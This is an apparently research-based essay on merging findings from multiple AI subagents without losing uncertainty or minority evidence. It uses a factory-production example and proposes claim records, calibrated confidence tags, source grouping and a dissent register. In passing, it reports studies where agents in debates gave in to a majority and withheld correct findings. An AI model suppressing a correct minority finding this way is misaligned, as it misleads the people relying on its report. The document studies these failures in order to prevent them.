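| Structured | Even chance | Prompts another search and appears beside the claim |

The structured merge needs several measures to get there, and they differ in how much evidence they have:

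| Measure | Failure it addresses | Basis | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim records | Doubt lost at the handoff | AI experiments on single fields; human practice for the rest | Longer reports |
| Trained confidence tags | Doubt lost at the handoff | AI experiments | Training the models |
| Sealed first judgments | Anchoring, withheld dissent | AI experiments on discussions | Some repeated work |
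| Grouping by original source | Overconfident fusion | AI experiments | Tracing sources |
| Arithmetic by formula | Overconfident fusion | AI experiments on artificial data | Usable numbers |
| Dissent register | Lost dissent | Human analysis; AI experiments on a related system | Further searches |
| Reader of unused evidence | Lost dissent, anchoring on a draft | Inference from failed AI runs | Another model call |
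| Likelihood and confidence apart | Overconfident wording | Human analysis | A sentence |
| Minority finding beside the claim | Lost dissent | Human analysis; one small study of readers | A sentence |

### Claim records

A claim record is a short form that a subagent fills in for each finding that could affect the answer. The sixth subagent's record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
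| Claim | An inspector saw no production line running on June 10 |
| Likelihood | 86% that production had not started, from a starting point of 50% |
| Confidence | Moderate: an official saw it in person, but on one visit |
| Source lineage | Inspector's own observation; no earlier source |
| Strongest counter-evidence | Company press release, June 3 |
| Searched without result | Operating permit (two searches of the state database) |

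The claim field records both what the inspector saw and what that implies, because a probability alone can omit a fact needed for another report. The integrating agent can use the starting point to work out how much this subagent's own evidence contributed. The last field shows whether nobody looked for a permit or two searches failed to find one.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) provides the best evidence for such fields. It gave language models sets of five web pages about invented places and organizations. In 100 sets, all five pages relied on the same weak source, such as an anonymous guess on a forum. In another 96 sets, at least two independent primary records supported the same kind of claim.

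When asked directly, GPT-4o recognized the claim's weak origin in 97 of the 100 sets. It then wrote a prose briefing, and a second step answered the question from that briefing without seeing the pages. The briefings often failed to convey the weakness, and in 76 cases the answer presented the claim as established. Adding GPT-4o's own one-word verdict to the same briefing reduced this to 3.

Jiao and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 supply the verdicts to four older OpenAI models. The older models accepted none of 400 weak claims and all 384 sound ones. A fixed English sentence worked as well as a data field, so the format matters less than preventing the next agent from rewording the verdict. Telling the models to explain the claim's origin in their own words also stopped them from accepting weak claims, but they accepted only 344 of the sound ones.

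A field transmits mistakes as reliably as correct information. When a weaker model wrongly labeled 41 of the weak sets as independent, the four models accepted the claim in 159 of 164 cases. The experiments also passed on only one claim at a time, while a research report may contain dozens.

*Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes SCEPTER, a system for biomedical literature that attaches the title, year, journal and study design to every claim it extracts. When SCEPTER merges duplicate claims, it keeps the details of all the supporting papers, and it discards any recommendation that it cannot trace to a publication. The paper shows that source details can be kept through extraction and merging, but not that keeping them makes the recommendations more accurate.

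### Numbers from subagents

One objection to the likelihood field is that subagents invent the number. A subagent can write "86%" as easily as "probably", and the second digit suggests a precision that nobody has measured.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives this objection some support. In tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently do better than a baseline that used only the number of the current step. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps, which is when a subagent writes its report.

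Good calibration at each step does not guarantee good calibration for the whole task. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time at each of two steps and reports 80% confidence each time. Both steps are right 64% of the time if the errors are independent, 80% if they always occur together, and 60% if they never do. An integrating agent that multiplies the two figures is therefore assuming that the errors are independent.

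Training can improve agents' confidence estimates. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to attach a probability to each answer it hands over. The agent first writes an assessment of its answer's reliability. Software then calculates the probability from the model's internal scores for two marker tokens, instead of having the model write a figure. One of the training rewards is 1 minus the answer's Brier score, so a wrong answer given 90% confidence earns 0.19, while one given 60% earns 0.64. The receiving agent also trains on these probabilities, with extra weight on the parts of its output that respond to them.

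Two arrangements were tested on questions that require several searches. In the handoff, one agent answers a sub-question and a second continues from its report. In report fusion, two agents answer the same sub-question and a third combines their reports.

| System | Handoff | Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Trained single agent | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Trained team without tags | 47.5% | 54.8% |
| Team with trained tags | 59.0% | 61.5% |
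| The same team with its tags hidden | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| The same team with random tags | 49.3% | 54.8% |
| Team trained without the direct calibration step | 52.4% | 51.8% |

Without tags, the handoff team did worse than a single agent. Hiding the tags removed most of the gain, which suggests that the tags caused it, although a team trained to expect tags might also struggle without them. In report fusion, leaving out the direct calibration step made the team less accurate than a team with no tags. A developer who only adds "state your confidence" to a prompt could therefore make the merge worse.

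Most developers can't retrain the models they use, but they can ask a model for probabilities on a few hundred questions with known answers and correct its later figures for its usual error. Until they have done so, the confidence field is more useful for deciding which findings to recheck first than for calculations. Even well-calibrated confidence figures wouldn't solve the problem in the factory example, because the first four subagents could each report 75% based on the same press release.

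### Sealed first judgments

An agent's judgment is sealed if the pipeline stores it before the agent sees any other agent's findings and never overwrites it. The agent may revise its judgment later, but the pipeline stores the revision as a new entry.

The evidence comes mostly from the discussions described earlier, in which agents grew more confident in wrong answers and sometimes withheld right ones. *Silent Dissent* (2026) also found that agents that gave in to a majority still represented the premise behind the right answer in their internal activity. This does not show that they believed the premise, and the other participants were scripted. But a sealed record would preserve that premise, which an integrating agent would miss if it read only the agents' latest statements.

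For parallel subagents, the measure matters from the second round on. If the new assignment is "five of six reports confirm that production has started; check the inspection", the subagent has a reason to explain the inspection away. Wording it as "Find out whether the factory had a running production line in June" avoids this. However, the new subagent will repeat some searches because it doesn't know what the others found.

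### Grouping claims by original source

The integrating agent should group claims by origin before counting them. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) offers a strict rule, under which two claims are independent only if both have known original sources and those sources do not overlap. In the factory example, reports 1 to 4 form one group, and reports 5 and 6 each form their own. A report with no traceable source would add no corroboration.

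The rule depends on accurate lineage, so someone has to read the interview to check how the haulage firm got its information. If the firm had only heard the company's announcement, report 5 would belong to the first group, and the odds would fall to 3 ÷ 6, or 1 to 2.

Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that reports alone are not enough to determine how much their agreement should count, so having software group similar reports, though easier, does not solve the problem. Suppose two reports agree and each is right 70% of the time. If the second copies the first, the claim is 70% likely to be true. If they are independent, it is 84.5% likely. The reports can be identical in both cases, so any single estimate based only on them is off by at least 7 percentage points in one case.

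Bara tested software that grouped sets of four reports by similarity of wording. Changing the wording altered the average number of groups by 1.43, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources altered it by only 0.04. The wording was deliberately misleading, so the software would probably do better on ordinary reports.

News articles are a more realistic test. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Their software recognized 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had rewritten. A second method, which checks whether a report adds new names, recognized most of the rewrites but only 17% of the real articles that shared a source with another article. Subagents therefore need to look for phrases that identify a source, such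 as "the company said in a statement", while they have the page open.

Telling the integrating agent about the overlap may not be enough either. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after seeing one report and 90% after seeing three identical reprints. A note that all three came from one wire story lowered this only to 82%. The same note lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate from 76% to zero. But when the three reports were worded differently, as news stories based on a press release usually are, Gemini accepted 36% of the claims despite the note.

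Removing the copies before the model sees them works more consistently. In a test with 15,084 real articles and inserted claims, phi4 accepted 57 to 67% of the false claims when it saw every report. Showing it one report per group reduced this to 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. The filter also reduced acceptance of true claims by 2.4 and 10 percentage points for the two models tested. Part of that loss comes from true claims losing their apparent support, and part may come from the software merging separate reports.

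A pipeline can limit the damage by leaving copies out of the merge but keeping their records. If a newspaper story also contains an interview with a factory worker, the interview should get its own record and its own group. Different sources can also share a hidden cause. For example, the haulage firm and the press officer might both have relied on the same manager, who exaggerated, and no record of documents would show this.

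### Arithmetic by formula

Once the claims are grouped, software can calculate the probability, and the integrating agent can put the result into words. For the factory, the software applies the pooling rule from the section on overconfident fusion to groups instead of reports.

Counting a group only once is slightly too strict, because reading a document several times protects against misreading. Bara measured this benefit by having a small language model read memos about 300 invented companies and estimate each company's revenue up to 32 times from the same memo. A formula then merged the estimates into a range meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

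| What the formula assumed | Ranges containing the true revenue |
|---|---|
| Independent readings, 1 reading | 94% |
| Independent readings, 32 readings | 26% |
| One memo, independent reading errors | 85–94%, depending on the number of readings |
| One memo, related reading errors | 94–95%, depending on the number of readings |

Knowing the source solved most of the problem. The rest came from the model repeating its own mistakes. Bara corrected for this only after seeing the simpler formula fall short. The estimates from that correction imply a correlation of about 0.81 between readings of the same memo. Four readings are then worth 1.16 independent ones, and 32 are worth 1.22, by the formula for the effective number of sources. If the same held for the press release, the probability that the factory had started production would rise from 50% to 54%.

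The "÷ 6" for the inspection is a judgment, so the objection about invented precision applies here too. A pipeline can address this by repeating the calculation with other reasonable values. Dividing the odds by 3 gives a probability of 67%, and dividing them by 12 gives 33%. The answer stays uncertain across this range, so the reader doesn't need to know which value is right. If one value gave 95% and another 40%, the final text should name the judgment the answer depends on.

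Replacing the numbers with words doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the start is "likely" based on either the press release or the haulage firm, which means 55 to 80% on the official US scale, and "very unlikely", or 5 to 20%, based on the inspection. Combining the ends of those ranges gives a probability anywhere from 7% to 80%. It is better to keep the numbers during the calculation and round only the result.

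*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that merges opinions before writing the summary. The system extracts what each film critic thought of the plot, the acting and other aspects. A formula then finds the overall verdict that disagrees least with the critics, and a language model only writes it up. This gave good results with all the models. When the models instead merged the reviews while writing, some, including GPT-5, did about as well, but others did much worse.

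The gain in consistency doesn't make the formula right for research. Film critics give opinions, and a review isn't false because another critic disagrees. In the factory example, a formula that minimizes the number of disagreements would choose "yes", since that contradicts one report instead of five.

### Has anyone built the missing aggregator?

Zhang's survey of May 2026 found that existing systems merged subagents' results by having a language model summarize them, a method it called "lossy and uncalibrated". None of the 84 works it covered modeled the uncertainty of the subagents' claims during the merge. *Position*, a paper from the same month, proposed that the orchestrator keep an explicit probability and use Bayes' rule to update it after each message according to the sender's reliability.

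Several systems have since filled part of the gap. Bara's formula, published in late summer, is the closest to what the survey described, but it merges numerical estimates of a single quantity and requires information about which reports share a source. Fan and colleagues' tagged teams, which followed in October, handle ordinary questions and use each report's probability, but the tags do not show whether two reports share a source.

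Two other systems estimate whether the final result is right. *UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) calculates one uncertainty score for an entire team discussion from the probabilities of the words the agents wrote. The score distinguished right from wrong answers better than the best existing method by an average of 10.5 AUROC points, and it needed no further model calls. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) combines a model's own uncertainty with feedback from tools into a running estimate of whether the agent will complete its task correctly. A user could learn from either score that the factory answer might be wrong, but not that the press release was the reason.

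These systems only partly fill the gap the survey identified, because none of them takes a set of research reports with many claims, groups the claims by source and returns a probability for each.

### A dissent register

The register is a list of every minority finding that would change the conclusion if it were true and that cites something a person can check. An entry stays open until someone closes it with a reason. For the factory, it could read:

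- **Contested claim:** the factory has started commercial production.
- **Minority finding:** an inspector saw no production line running on June 10 (report 6).
- **What would settle it:** the operating permit, or a second inspection.
- **Status:** open.

A valid reason for closing an entry refers to evidence, for example "the inspector visited the old building across the road" or "a later inspection on June 24 found two lines running". "Five other reports disagree" does not qualify. Software can refuse to close an entry unless the reason cites a claim record, but it can't judge whether the reason is good. The planted-minority test in the section on lost dissent can check that.

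This idea comes from human analysis, where US agencies could add dissents to the Iraq estimate but nobody had to answer them. The most similar AI design is in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026), which places a gate between a debate and the published summary. One model writes the summary, and another checks each sentence against the record of the debate. If fewer than 95% of the sentences have support, the first model revises the summary. After three failed attempts, the system prints a divergence report that lists the unresolved claims and the conflicting sources.

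They ran the gate on 90 simulated crisis-committee debates. The revisions raised the share of supported sentences from 29% to 62% in severe conflicts and from 18% to 59% in mild ones. Most summaries still failed, so 75% of the severe conflicts and 60% of the mild ones ended in a divergence report.

The setup encouraged the problem because the writing model had no option to say that the committee disagreed. The model that enforced the standard also measured the improvement. But the high rejection rate in mild conflicts suggests a practical drawback of gating the whole document, which withholds the sound claims along with the bad ones. A register can instead leave one claim open and let the rest through.

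A register would create false balance if the final text gave every open entry equal space, because a lone, poor source would then have the same standing as five good ones. If the five positive reports about the factory had come from five separate documents of the stated strength, the odds would be 27 to 1 in favor of the start, even with the inspection included. The text could then call the start "almost certain" and mention the inspection in a clause.

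### Deciding when to search again

An open entry is a good reason to search again, but a pipeline can also look for signs of uncertainty in the subagents' answers. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes an orchestrator that does this. For each answer from a worker agent, the system generates four more answers to the same prompt and computes two measures. Semantic entropy is high when the answers contradict one another, and semantic density is low when they are vague or scattered. If either measure crosses a threshold, the orchestrator asks again, switches to another worker or consults several workers.

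| Questions | Without the measures | With the measures |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: common misconceptions | 19% | 41% |
| StrategyQA: yes-or-no questions with hidden steps | 70% | 78% |
| MuSiQue: facts from several documents | 55% | 45% |
| HotpotQA: facts from several documents | 68% | 54% |

The measures lowered scores by 10 and 14 points in the last two rows, which are the most like research. The extra prompts mostly led the workers to repeat the same mistaken approach, and they overturned many correct answers. The researchers ran most configurations only once, but these losses are too large to ignore.

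Consistency is also weak evidence that an answer is true. In one run that used only the entropy measure, a worker answered incorrectly that Andrew Mellon founded the University of Pittsburgh. Its repeated answers agreed closely enough to pass, and the orchestrator based its conclusion on the mistake. The same would happen with the factory, since a subagent that reads the press release five times will report each time that production has started.

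Confidence tags did slightly better at choosing what to recheck. Fan and colleagues sent the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence back for another round of searching, which raised overall accuracy by about 0.7 points in both arrangements. Rechecking a random 20% changed accuracy by −0.2 points in the handoff and +0.1 in fusion. These gains are small for the effort. A conflict between two independent source groups is probably a better trigger for rechecking, because the next subagent would know what to look for, but this inference needs its own test.

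### A second reader for the unused evidence

In this design, a second reader reviews the evidence the draft does not cite, because a checker that reads only the draft and its citations sees only the evidence the author chose. Software takes all the claim records and pages from the search, removes those the draft cites, and gives the rest to the second reader with the question and the conclusion. The second reader lists any item that would change the conclusion, and each one becomes an entry in the register.

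If the integrating agent had followed the vote and cited only the five positive reports, the second reader would see the inspection first. The same step can also recover evidence that a subagent read but left out of its report, if the pipeline saved the pages.

The argument for using this reader is based on the study of 95 failed runs, in which an AI annotator judged that such a reader could have addressed most of the errors. The reader has not been tested, and it can't help if the draft cites the inspection but misinterprets it.

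The choice of checking model seems to matter. When Masłowski and Chudziak used the same small Gemini model to write and to check, it approved 85.6% of the unsound compromises. A stronger model from the same family rejected 63.3% of the texts. A stronger checker would still have missed many, and the experiment can't show whether the improvement came from using a stronger model or from using a different model from the writer.

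Token use becomes a fair objection here. Suppose each of the six subagents reads 60,000 tokens of web pages and returns five claim records of 150 tokens. The records total 4,500 tokens, a little over 1% of the 360,000 that the subagents read. Giving the second reader every unused page could nearly double the number of tokens read, so it should start with the unused records and the passages that mention the contested claim. Each further search uses about another 60,000 tokens. Most of the extra tokens therefore go to acting on doubts rather than recording them, and a developer can limit this by running further searches only on entries that could change the answer.

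### The final text

The structured merge could produce this paragraph about the factory:

> There is a roughly even chance that the factory has started commercial production. The company announced the start on June 3 and a haulage firm says it collects finished batteries, but a state inspector found no production line running on June 10. Several news stories repeat the announcement without adding evidence. Confidence is low because the estimate depends on three sources, and two searches for an operating permit did not find one.

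The first sentence gives the likelihood, and the last gives the confidence and the reasons for it, to keep readers from confusing the two. This follows the US rule for intelligence analysts, though there is little evidence for the rule beyond the confusion it was meant to prevent. The contrary finding is in the same sentence as the evidence it contradicts, whereas the dissent on uranium from Niger was misplaced, away from the claim it disputed.

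Readers may still skip caveats. Masłowski and Chudziak showed 33 people the record of a debate and two summaries of it, an ordinary one and a divergence report. Most of the participants were students or graduates in technical subjects. Two-thirds found the ordinary summary more fluent and diplomatic. But when the conflict was severe, 76% judged the divergence report more faithful to the evidence. They also trusted it more, at 3.27 against 2.45 on a five-point scale.

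These readers had the evidence in front of them and knew they were comparing two texts. Someone who reads a single report in a hurry may behave differently. The safest response is to put the doubt into the conclusion itself, for example by writing that there is a "roughly even chance" that production has started. If the conclusion is only "production has started", a reader who stops there gets the wrong answer, however good the caveats below it are. A developer can check whether the doubt comes across by having people read the report quickly and then asking how likely they think the claim is.

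Any later agent that shortens or polishes the text can undo this work, as the editors of the Iraq White Paper did. After the last edit, software should confirm that each key claim still has its stated likelihood and that every open entry in the register still appears beside the claim it contests.

### One strong agent with all the evidence

All these measures address problems caused by dividing the work, so a developer could instead give one strong agent all the documents. It would read the press release, the stories that quote it and the inspection together, and no subagent could drop a caveat. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that for a question asked once, getting a direct answer from a capable model may be simpler than using their labels.

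Their results partly support this. When models answered directly from the five pages, GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models treated at most 5% of the weak claims as established. The other seven models did so for 29 to 96%. Some of the good results came from models detecting wording in the original page that marked the claim as a guess. When every page had the same neutral wording and only the citations showed a shared origin, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 clearly changed their answers. The factory example is closer to this harder test, because a press release doesn't contain wording that marks its claims as guesses.

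Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model at its release, accepted all 80 false claims that Metales and colleagues presented in three differently worded reports. The leading models of late 2026 may do better, but an agent that can read all the evidence at once may still count it incorrectly.

Fan and colleagues found that a tagged team was more accurate than a single agent, which was more accurate than a plain handoff. They used a small model and allowed three searches per question. A single agent with a stronger model and more room for documents would gain less from dividing the work.

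A fair comparison would give both designs the same saved documents and the same token budget, and include copied sources and a correct minority finding. *GraphEcho* (2026) has a suitable layout. It starts with one item for a claim and one against, then adds four restatements of the supporting item, and separately tests five supporting items with different origins. A good system should give the same answer with or without the restatements, and become more certain when the five supporting items have different origins.

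A single agent can also keep claim records, group them by source and leave the arithmetic to software. A team can have one strong agent read the original documents behind the few claims that decide the answer. In the factory example, these are the press release, the interview and the inspection report. A single agent with claim records is the better starting point when the evidence fits easily into one context window. Subagents become worthwhile when the search is too broad for one agent, which is also when the integrating agent most needs their records.
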